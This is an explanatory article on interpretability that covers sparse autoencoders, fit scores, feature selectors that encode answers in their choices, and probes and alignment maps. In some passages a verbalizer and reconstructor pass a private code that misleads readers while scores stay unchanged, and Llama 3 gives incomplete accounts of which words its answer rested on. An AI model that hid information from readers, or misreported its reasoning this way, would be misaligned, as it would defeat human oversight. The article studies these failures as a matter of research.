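# Expressive Explainers in Interpretability: Fidelity, Legibility and Who Gets Credit for the Explanation

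## What a learned explainer is and what its scores measure

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. One common method is to train a second model, called the explainer, and offer its output or parts as an account of the network under study, called the target model. Some explainers are little more than a pair of matrices, while others are two full language models working together. More expressive explainers, which can compute more complicated functions, usually fit their targets better. They don't necessarily explain them better, because some of the fit can come from the explainer itself.

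A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations. In a language model, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by matrices of learned weights, applies simple nonlinear functions and passes the resulting lists to the next layer. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer for one token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, an activation has 768 numbers.

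Those numbers rarely mean anything individually. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents far more features (properties of the text, such as being in legal language) than an activation has numbers. It does this by giving each feature its own direction in the 768-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap. If the hypothesis is right, an activation is a sum of a few feature vectors from a very large set, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present, and the explainer's job is to find that set.

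### The sparse autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input into an internal code, and a decoder turns the code back into a copy of the input. Copying would be trivial if the code could hold anything, so designers restrict it, traditionally by making it smaller than the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a code much larger than its input but lets only a few units of the code be nonzero at a time. Up to a change of letters, Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, write the plain version in two lines:

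z = S(ReLU(Ex + b))

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the activation, a vector of d numbers. The matrix E has m rows, with m much larger than d, and Ex measures how far x points along each row. ReLU sets negative results to zero. S is the sparsity step; in the TopK variant it keeps the k largest entries and zeroes the rest. The result is the code z, and each of its m entries is a latent. The decoder multiplies each active latent by its own column of D, then sums the results and a constant vector c to produce the reconstruction x̂. The columns of D are the learned dictionary. Since the decoder only scales and adds, we can calculate exactly how much each latent contributed to x̂.

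In a toy example, the activation is x = (3, 4.1) and the dictionary has three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The rows of E are the same three vectors, and b and c are zero. Then Ex gives 3, 4.1 and 5.08. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 5.08, and the decoder returns 5.08 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.05, 4.06). One latent therefore reconstructs x almost exactly, with a squared error of 0.0036.

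Training adjusts E, b, D and c to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small over millions of activations. Instead of using TopK, the older method adds a penalty to the loss, λ times the sum of the latent values, which pushes most latents to zero but also shrinks the rest. TopK avoids the shrinkage and fixes the number of active latents directly, which is why Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it for an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Papers report the average number of active latents as L0.

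The sparsity limit makes the code worth looking at, but it doesn't guarantee that the code has structure. If k is close to d, reconstruction is trivial. At the other extreme, as Gao and colleagues note, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could give every possible activation its own dictionary vector. This SAE would reconstruct perfectly at the greatest possible sparsity but have no structure.

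None of this training involves words, and the loss doesn't favour latents that a person could name. The labels come afterwards. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, shows a language model passages that activate a latent, mostly the strongest cases, and has it write a description. A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict which of fourteen unmarked passages activate the latent. The judge's accuracy is the latent's interpretability score.

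Such scores can be high even when a label is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label covering every "stop" still scored well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports labels that were wrong. It also reports a latent that is active on the English phrase "living room" but not on its French translation, so a label that named the concept would be too broad. Researchers still disagree about how readable latents are overall.

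### Two scores for the fit

The most common score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE). With x̄ for the mean activation over a test set,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The denominator, the total variance, is the error of an explainer that always returns the mean activation. If that error is 10 and the trained explainer's error is 3, FVE is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect explainer gets 1, one that only matches the mean's error gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

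The other score comes from splicing. The experimenter runs the target with the activation x at the chosen layer replaced by the reconstruction x̂, and measures how much the target's loss rises. The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the target assigned to the actual next token. If splicing lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4 on some token, the loss there rises from 0.69 to 0.92. The average rise is called the loss increase under splicing. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on the test text, and splicing in an ordinary SAE adds 0.145.

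Some papers convert the increase in loss into a percentage of loss "recovered", relative to the damage from setting the activation to zero. This produces high scores because zeroing an activation damages the model so badly that almost any explainer does well by comparison. The 16-million-latent SAE of Gao and colleagues scores 98.2% on this measure, yet splicing it into GPT-4 raises the loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

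FVE and loss increase can disagree because they weigh errors differently. FVE weighs a direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. The loss depends on how the later layers use that direction, and activations can vary a lot along a direction that has little effect on the loss, or the reverse.

There is a drastic case of lopsided variance in Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Many language models produce a few enormous values at certain tokens, and these pile up most of the variance along a single direction. If w is that direction's share of the variance, then

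unexplained share = w × (share missed along it) + (1 − w) × (share missed elsewhere)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. SAEs for this model reconstruct the big direction almost exactly, so they explain 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance everywhere else. The overall score understates the error outside that one direction by a factor of about 890. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B barely changed FVE, though the loss after splicing generally improved. Presumably the extra latents went to low-variance directions that the later layers use.

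The loss increase may miss changes in how the network reaches its output. Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs directly on the target's output, ignoring reconstruction. One of these matched the ordinary SAE's loss increase (0.144 against 0.145) with 27.5 active latents per token instead of 69.4, but its reconstructions were much worse at every later layer. The network may therefore process the spliced activations differently yet produce the same output. An average can also hide damage on a specific task. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on GPT-2 small to preserve linearly readable information. When spliced in, they stayed as close to the original model's predictions on ordinary text as standard SAEs did, or slightly closer, but were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at picking the right name to finish a sentence.

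### Fidelity, legibility and faithfulness

FVE and loss increase both measure fidelity, which is how closely the explainer reproduces the target's activations or outputs. Legibility is how well a person can understand the explanation and use it to predict the target. Faithfulness is whether the explanation describes what the target does, rather than only matching its activations or outputs.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) takes as its benchmark an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked their model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that an internal "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In an intervention like this, researchers change an internal state of the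 target model and check whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

Suppose three explainers are given the Texas activation. The first returns 64 unlabelled latent values, from which its decoder rebuilds the vector almost exactly, so it has high fidelity but no legibility. The second writes "the state is Texas", which is legible and, judging by the intervention, faithful, but has poor fidelity because one fact leaves out most of the vector. The third writes "a sentence about cattle", and its decoder has learned to turn those words into the right vector. This explanation is legible and scores well on FVE, but it is false. As Šekrst and Geld put it, a text can identify an activation without describing it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warned about explanations that convince people without reflecting the model's reasoning, and called them possibly the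 worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

The cattle example is made up, but fidelity can also be a poor guide to truth in data where researchers know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 known feature vectors, with about 20 present at a time. Some features were common and most were rare. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct sparsity. All four explained about 71% of the variance (an FVE of 0.71) but missed most of the true features. TopK did best, recovering 43%, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all from among the most common.

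### Training two things together

"Joint training" has two meanings in this literature, and they carry different risks. In the first, an encoder and a decoder train together on one reconstruction score while the target model's weights stay frozen. SAEs train this way, and so does the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026). In their system, one language model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into English, and another, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation. Their paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, points out that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation's content. The risk is a private code, a convention between the two trained parts that carries information an outside reader cannot see or would misread.

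Other methods train the explainer together with the target. *Codebook Features* (2023) puts a sparse, discrete bottleneck into each hidden layer of a network and trains the network's weights along with it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, adds simple linear predictors to the target during training so that chosen content stays easy to read from its activations. The explainer can then genuinely fit the target, but training has also made the target easier to explain. This is a problem for an auditor who has to explain an existing model, though not for a developer who plans to deploy the altered network.

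### Who gets the credit

If a more expressive explainer raises FVE from 0.7 to 0.8, the question of credit is whether the gain came from structure in the target, the explainer's own computation, or a convention between the explainer's parts.

- If structure in the target produced it, interventions on the target that use the newly explained part should change its behaviour as the explanation predicts.
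- If the explainer's own computation produced it, much of the gain should survive when random vectors replace the directions that the explainer learned from the target.
- If a private convention produced it, the gain should shrink when a reconstructor that never trained with this encoder does the decoding.

A gain can have several sources, and none of these observations is conclusive alone. Korznikov and colleagues ran the random-vector test on SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B. A fully trained JumpReLU SAE, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, explained 0.85 of the variance, while one with a dictionary of random vectors, frozen throughout training, explained 0.58. An encoder that picks well from tens of thousands of random directions can therefore explain more than half the variance, and learning the directions adds another 0.27. Their more striking baseline explained 0.79 while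 keeping each vector at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. This is a weaker control than it sounds, because up to 36% of each vector's squared length can still be learned.

The same experiments make the intervention test harder to interpret. On a benchmark that tries to edit one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing its language, the nearly random dictionaries scored as well as the fully trained ones (0.73 against 0.72). The benchmark trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, so the mask may account for some of the success.

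Private conventions are the hardest of the three to detect from a score, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves why. Suppose a verbalizer that writes true explanations starts swapping "Texas" and "cattle" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before decoding. Every reconstruction score stays exactly the same, but a person reading the text now learns something false. A relabelling like this does little harm in an SAE, where latents have no meaning until somebody inspects them and assigns one, but English words already have meanings. The problem is older than text-writing explainers, since feature selectors could already pass answers to their own predictors through their choice of features.

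Denamganaï and Dingeto therefore both use an independent reconstructor as a control. A drop in the score after replacing the original reconstructor is still ambiguous, since the new one may simply be worse at reconstruction. Dingeto addresses this by looking at individual claims. A weak reconstructor should lose true and false claims alike, whereas the loss of a private code should mainly affect the false wording that the original explainer and reconstructor had come to rely on.

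## Feature selectors that passed the answer to their own predictor

The independent reconstructor is a new version of a control that researchers developed in 2021 for feature selectors. A feature selector is an explainer that works on the target's input rather than its activations. It takes one input, such as a movie review or an X-ray, and returns the few words or pixels that supposedly mattered most for the output. Older methods such as LIME and SHAP find them by running the target on thousands of altered copies of each input. L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019) instead train one network to select the features in a single pass and a second network to score its selections. These two methods are the earliest clear case of a private code between two parts of an explainer.

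### A selector, a predictor and one score

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents L2X, a method for explaining existing classifiers. Its selector gives each input feature an importance weight and uses the weights to draw at most k features at random. L2X sets the other features to zero, and the predictor guesses the classifier's output from what is left. Ideally, the selected features would have the highest possible mutual information with that output, meaning that knowing them would remove the most uncertainty about it. Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, so L2X maximises a lower bound, which is, up to a constant, the average log-probability that the predictor gives to the classifier's output.

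*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) dropped the fixed k. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of selection and is penalized for each feature it selects, so the number of selected features can vary between inputs. A third network only reduces noise in training. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that INVASE's predictor learns from the true labels rather than from an existing model's predictions, so there is no separate model to explain.

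Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, put both methods in one form. Training maximises the average, over the data and the selector's random choices, of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s)

Here x is the input and y is the label, or the target's output if there is a target. The selection s has a one for each selected feature and a zero for each of the others, and m(x, s) is the input with the unselected features masked. The predictor assigns probability q to y, R(s) grows with the number of selected features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. L2X uses a limit of k selected features instead of the penalty. INVASE formally has separate losses for its selector and predictor, but *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that they differ only by the penalty, which doesn't depend on the predictor's weights. So a single score trains both networks,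 and that score doesn't depend on whether the predictor uses the values of the selected features or the fact that the selector chose them.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to select ten words from each movie review in a set that averaged 231 words per review. A classifier reached the same verdict from those ten words as from the full text on over 90% of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people who read the whole review. Neither the classifier nor the readers had trained with the selector, so they could not have learned an arbitrary code from it.

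### Ninety-six percent from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues then trained L2X on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. They tried several values of k, the number of pixels selected, and kept the smallest one whose accuracy was within 5% of a network given the whole image, which was k = 1. From one pixel per image, the predictor named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the network given all 784.

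The brightness of one pixel can't support this. If pixels were either black or white, a predictor that always received the same pixel could give only two answers, and with ten equally common digits it would be right at most 20% of the time. But L2X's selector chooses different pixels for different images, so the choice of pixel can also convey information. Choosing one of 784 pixels can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, while naming one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The selector receives the whole image, so it can classify the digit and then select a pixel from one region for every 3 and from another region for every 7. The predictor only has to learn which region goes with which digit.

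The 96% accuracy is real, but almost all of it comes from the convention between the two networks. A person who looks at the selected pixel learns nothing about what distinguishes a 3 from other digits.

### Why the best score goes to a code

This was not bad luck in training. Jethani and colleagues prove two lemmas about the selections that maximise the joint objective.

Lemma 1 covers tasks where the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty rises with every extra feature. In these tasks, the best-scoring selector chooses at most one feature per input. With D features, there are D + 1 ways to do this, including selecting nothing, which is enough to give each class its own selection. The selector classifies the input and outputs the selection for that class, and the predictor looks up the class from the selection. Prediction is then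 already perfect, so selecting more features would only add to the penalty. Designers add the penalty to keep explanations short enough to read, but in these tasks it favors a selector whose explanations people can't read.

A companion result covers uncertain labels, where each possible selection can encode a different set of class probabilities. Selecting at most two of 784 pixels allows 307,721 selections, enough to encode small differences in confidence without the predictor using any pixel's brightness.

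Lemma 2 concerns a subtler failure, in which the selected features are informative but an important one is missing. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death in patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, cardiac imaging is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. They call features like troponin, which determine which other features matter, control flow features. A jointly trained selector can check the troponin value and select only the appropriate image. The predictor can then infer whether troponin was abnormal from which image it received, but a doctor reading the explanation would conclude that troponin played no part.

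In the lemma, Jethani and colleagues prove that this omission is optimal whenever the label comes from a decision tree whose leaves use distinct sets of features. They compare a selector that reveals every feature on the path through the tree with one that reveals only the features at the leaf. Since each leaf has its own set, the set identifies the leaf, and both selectors allow equally good predictions. The second incurs a smaller penalty because it leaves out the branching features.

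Both lemmas describe the optimum, which real training may not reach. On MNIST, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attributed to poor optimisation.

### An evaluator that never trained with the selector

In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) trained two models together, an explainer that selects words from a text and a simple "layperson" model that guesses a classifier's verdict from those words. They already worried that the pair would settle on a trivial protocol in which the chosen words were just a code for the verdict. To prevent this, they banned very common words from the messages and hid the classifier's verdict from the explainer most of the time. These precautions make a code harder to learn, but an explainer that sees the whole text can still work out the verdict.

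Jethani and colleagues scored selectors with a separate network, EVAL-X, instead of the selector's own predictor. EVAL-X learns to predict the label from randomly masked inputs, where a coin flip decides whether to keep each feature. These masks carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X can't learn to infer the label from the mask itself. With ideal training, it gives the true probability of each label given the values of any subset of features. The experimenter then gives EVAL-X the features the selector chose and checks how well it predicts the label.

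The evaluator that scores an explanation should not have trained alongside the explainer or on the finished explanations. An earlier test called ROAR retrains a model on masked inputs, and if the masks contain a code, the new model can learn it just as the old one did. Chen and colleagues had avoided this by using the original classifier, but it had never trained on mostly blank inputs, so its outputs on them are hard to interpret.

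REAL-X builds the same idea into the explainer. Its predictor trains only on random masks, while its selector trains to make that predictor assign a high probability to the label, minus a penalty for each feature. The selector can adapt to the predictor, but the predictor can't adapt to the selector. As a control, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which has REAL-X's optimiser and penalty but trains its two networks jointly. On MNIST the results were:

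| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X falls almost to chance with a new evaluator. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is better evidence for the repair, because those two methods differ mainly in how they train the predictor. REAL-X still loses seven points, presumably because its selector learned to exploit quirks of its own predictor, which can happen even when the predictor is frozen.

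They also built three artificial datasets with eleven features each, where one feature determined which of the others produced the label. REAL-X selected this deciding feature every time. L2X selected it in 24–62% of cases, INVASE in 38–47% and BASE-X in 25–35%. The EVAL-X scores hardly show this difference. On the first dataset, BASE-X missed the deciding feature 65% of the time and still scored 0.762, compared with 0.774 for REAL-X, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EVAL-X is very good at exposing a selector that encodes the answer in one pixel, but it is much less sensitive to the omission of a deciding feature.

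The last experiment used chest X-rays, half of them showing an enlarged heart, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. L2X's accuracy dropped from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% under EVAL-X, and BASE-X's dropped from 74.3% to 51.7%. Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays, in random order, by whether the selected regions gave enough information to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. REAL-X should do well under EVAL-X because it trains on almost the same measure that EVAL-X reports. The radiologist study was small, but it matters because their judgement was independent of that measure. The study does not show whether a network diagnosing the same X-rays would rely on those regions.

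### What the repair costs and what it misses

On the artificial datasets, irrelevant features made up 3–11% of REAL-X's selections, compared with 1–3% of INVASE's. Jethani and colleagues attribute REAL-X's higher rate to the requirement that its predictor predict from randomly selected features.

The evaluator also has to predict from any subset of features, which is much harder than predicting from one selector's choices. With eleven features there are 2,048 possible subsets, so Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X by training a separate model for each. EVAL-X scored the selections up to 0.027 lower than those models did, and REAL-X ranked first either way. This check is impossible with 784 pixels. Keeping each pixel with probability one half leaves about 392 visible, nearly always between 350 and 434, so the evaluator almost never trains on an image with only one visible pixel. Its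 11.4% for L2X is therefore a rough estimate of what the pixel's value reveals. The counting argument is stronger evidence that the pixel's location gave the predictor the answer.

A deeper problem is that a selector can benefit from hidden information even when the evaluator can't read the code. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, made this precise. Let v be the selected features and a their values. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur,

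P(y | values a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(y | values a)

Suppose a selector shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair colour when a cold is likely. You could then diagnose pneumonia from seeing which feature was shown, even though height itself is unrelated to pneumonia.

An example with three fair coin flips, a, b and c, shows how an encoding explanation can score best under EVAL-X. The label copies a with 90% probability if c is 1, and b with 90% probability if c is 0, so c has the same role as troponin. A selector that may show only one flip shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The evaluator doesn't infer c from this choice, so it gives the label a 70% chance of matching whichever flip it receives (the average of 90% and 50%). The label actually matches 90% of the time, because the selector always shows the flip that the label tends to copy. The average log-probability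 is 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44, compared with −0.61 for always showing a, which encodes nothing, and −0.69 for always showing c. The encoding explanation scores highest even though the evaluator never trained with the selector and ignores its code.

A selector that may show two flips can reveal c along with the flip that counts and score −0.33, the best possible. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that an explanation with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but that a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable, in which case an encoding explanation may score highest among those allowed. Such limits are common because people want short explanations.

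REAL-X fails in the same way. Puli and colleagues ran it on images made of four patches, where the colour of one patch decided which of two animal pictures determined the label. When allowed only one patch, REAL-X selected the animal picture that determined the label and left out the colour patch on every image. In simulated data, it made the equivalent selection on at least 80% of inputs.

Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from EVAL-X for whatever the selector's choice reveals about the label beyond the selected values. On the patch images, the explanation that hid the colour scored −0.41 under EVAL-X, better than the −0.61 for always showing the same patch. Under STRIPE-X, it fell to −0.87, while always showing the same patch still scored −0.61. But the penalty comes from another trained classifier, and if that classifier is inaccurate, an explanation that doesn't encode the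 label can get a bad score. The weight on the penalty is also a judgement call, because too small a weight leaves some encoding insufficiently penalised and a large one magnifies the classifier's errors.

Encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model, short reviews that described the writer's day with one adjective and a movie with another. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the movie and for every word it had based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the correct adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective was correct.

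Selected words can also mislead people who have no access to a code. In another example from Puli and colleagues, a review calls the day "terrible" and the movie "not great". A selector that has detected the negative verdict could return "terrible", because that word is the stronger sign of a bad review. A human reader would then guess the verdict correctly but be wrong about the reason. The human test of L2X is evidence against arbitrary codes, but it can't rule out this kind of encoding.

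More recently, *Hide&Seek* (2026) keeps training the selector and predictor together but tries to remove the leak, which it traces to the value that replaces a hidden feature, usually zero. If a café's profit depends on different things on warm and cool days, a selector can signal a warm day by hiding the temperature only when it is at least 20 °C, and the predictor can then treat a zero as "warm". The method prevents the predictor from using the replacement value as information.

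Even a selection with no hidden information leaves much unexplained. Puli and colleagues imagine a model that correctly answers "Eileen Gu" when asked who won the ski halfpipe at the X Games three years after her debut in 2021. A feature selector might return "ski halfpipe" and "3 years after her debut in 2021". Those are the right words, but they don't show how the model got from them to the name.

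## Probes and alignment maps strong enough to find any algorithm

Researchers study activations to look for the steps between an input and an answer. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activation at some layer and learns to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The network's weights stay frozen. If the probe does well on new text, the activation must carry information about the property.

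But if an activation does little more than identify the word, a powerful probe can still memorise which words are usually nouns, and the experimenter may then credit the network with grammar that the probe learned from its labels. This possibility led to a dispute in 2019 and 2020 about how powerful a probe should be. The dispute returned later with alignment maps, which are much more ambitious explainers.

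### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe could memorise by training it to predict random labels instead of grammatical ones. Each word kept the same label throughout, so "cat" might always have label 17, and a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 95% is poor evidence about the network. The 95% would be much better evidence if the probe scored 60% on the random labels. In their part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were about as accurate as probes with a hidden layer, but much more selective.

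A control task only detects memorisation, though. A probe could be bad at learning random labels and still compute some of the grammar itself.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is for a probe to learn a property from activations. A sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels, which it must transmit in blocks. Before each block, both train the same probe on the labels sent so far. A label to which the probe gives probability p then takes −log₂ p bits to send, so a label with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/8 takes three. The description length is the total number of bits. If a property is easy to read from the activations, the probe predicts well after a few blocks and the description length is small. Random labels still take many bits, even with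 a probe that could eventually memorise them all, because knowing the label of "cat" doesn't help predict the label of "dog". Researchers later penalised SAEs for description length in a similar way.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for using the most powerful probe available to estimate how much information an activation carries about grammar, because a weaker probe gives an underestimate. But the network computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, they contain exactly as much. A perfect probe would then find every property that anyone could work out from the text, even in an untrained network.

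So whether the information is present matters less than how easily the network could extract it and whether the network uses it at all. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers never agreed on how to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity. Many turned to interventions instead, hoping to learn whether the network used the information they had found.

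### Swapping internal states between two inputs

Causal abstraction is the most developed version of this idea. The researcher writes down a candidate algorithm as a few variables, each calculated from earlier ones. The network implements the algorithm if matching interventions on the algorithm and the network always have matching effects.

The standard test case is hierarchical equality, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have given versions of this task to infants, chimpanzees and pigeons. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and then compares them.

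Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small handmade network that does this for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

If x₁ and x₂ match, h₁ and h₂ are both zero, and otherwise one of them is 1. These two neurons together therefore hold the variable "the first pair matches". The later layers compare the two pairs. An interchange intervention tests this as follows:

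1. Run the network on a base input, say (1, 1, 0, 1). The hidden layer is (0, 0, 0, 1). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input, say (0, 1, 0, 0). The hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 0). Only the second pair matches, so the answer is again no.
3. Run the base input again, but replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from the source run. The hidden layer is now (0, 1, 0, 1). Let the later layers finish.
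4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The first pair now counts as different, and so does the second, so the algorithm's answer is yes. The network should also answer yes, and it does.

Both original answers were no, so the swap can't have succeeded by copying the answer from the source run. Interchange accuracy is the share of such swaps, across many input pairs, after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With yes-or-no answers, guessing gives about 50%.

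Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, no group of neurons in a trained equality network behaved like either variable, but the variables appeared after a rotation of the activation space. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, an invertible function φ that translates activations into new coordinates. The experimenter calculates φ(h) for both inputs, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, and applies φ⁻¹ to get an activation the network can continue from.

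Researchers usually find φ by distributed alignment search. They freeze the network and adjust φ by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's. They therefore train φ on the same score they later use as evidence for the algorithm, although the final test uses new pairs of inputs. A rotation can do little computation of its own, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation.

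### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it. Their Theorem 1 needs five assumptions:

- One could list all possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This holds for texts and for digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
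- At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation would make the rest of the network give that answer.
- The network has at least one neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in layers that respect the order of calculation, and a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The paper also proves that transformers with random weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct, ignoring rounding. The assumption that every answer is reachable can fail in theory for language models, because their last layer may be too narrow for their vocabulary. This seems rare in practice.

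The proof constructs φ as a kind of infinite lookup table. The inputs can be put in a list, so only countably many activations occur at a layer. There are uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each activation its own code number in every coordinate. Each coordinate of φ(h) then identifies the whole activation, and therefore the whole input. The coordinate for "the first pair matches" thus encodes the rest of the input along with that variable.

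After a swap, one coordinate identifies the source input and the others still identify the base input. No ordinary run produces this mixture, so φ⁻¹ can be defined freely on it. The construction maps the mixture to an activation that makes the network output what the algorithm would output after the same swap, which is yes for the two inputs above. Networks are continuous, so uncountably many activations lead to that output, enough to give every mixture its own and keep φ invertible.

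So φ⁻¹ carries out the whole algorithm, and the rest of the network only turns the chosen activation into an output. The network must still be able to solve the task by itself, because without a swap φ⁻¹ exactly undoes φ.

### Random networks that pass the test

An infinite lookup table can't exist in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also tried trainable maps. The simplest was the identity map, which swaps neurons directly. They compared it with a rotation-like linear map and with a reversible network, a neural network that can be run backwards exactly. Adding layers to the reversible network or widening them can make it more expressive.

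The network trained on the equality task had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate. Each x was a list of four numbers. With linear maps, interchange accuracy for the two-variable algorithm fell substantially at the third layer, but with a ten-layer reversible map it was nearly perfect at all three layers. The conclusion that the network stores the two comparisons early on and has merged them by the third layer therefore depends on the choice of map. The most complex maps also reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

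The language-model experiments used indirect object identification. A prompt introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone but stops before naming the recipient. The right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses one variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. The targets were four models with 31 million to 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also released training checkpoints.

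Of the four models, only the two largest learned the task. Yet with random weights, all four had perfect or nearly perfect interchange accuracy under a reversible map. For the two smallest models, alignment was worse after training. The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer reversible map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before training started. A high score under such a map is therefore not evidence of how a network does the task, because networks that can't do the task can also get one.

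These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They can probably do so because they score only runs with a swap, not runs in which the network has to produce the answer unaided.

All three kinds of map stayed near chance (50%) on one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is a copy of x₁ and which leaves all the comparisons until later. The theorem implies that a suitable φ exists for this algorithm too, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why the maps failed. They found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million, so the network hadn't lost x₁. The reversible map failed even on its own training data, reaching no more than 55% with 1.28 million swaps. With only 1,000 training swaps, it passed 99% on those swaps, which suggests that it could memorise a small set of swaps but not a large one.

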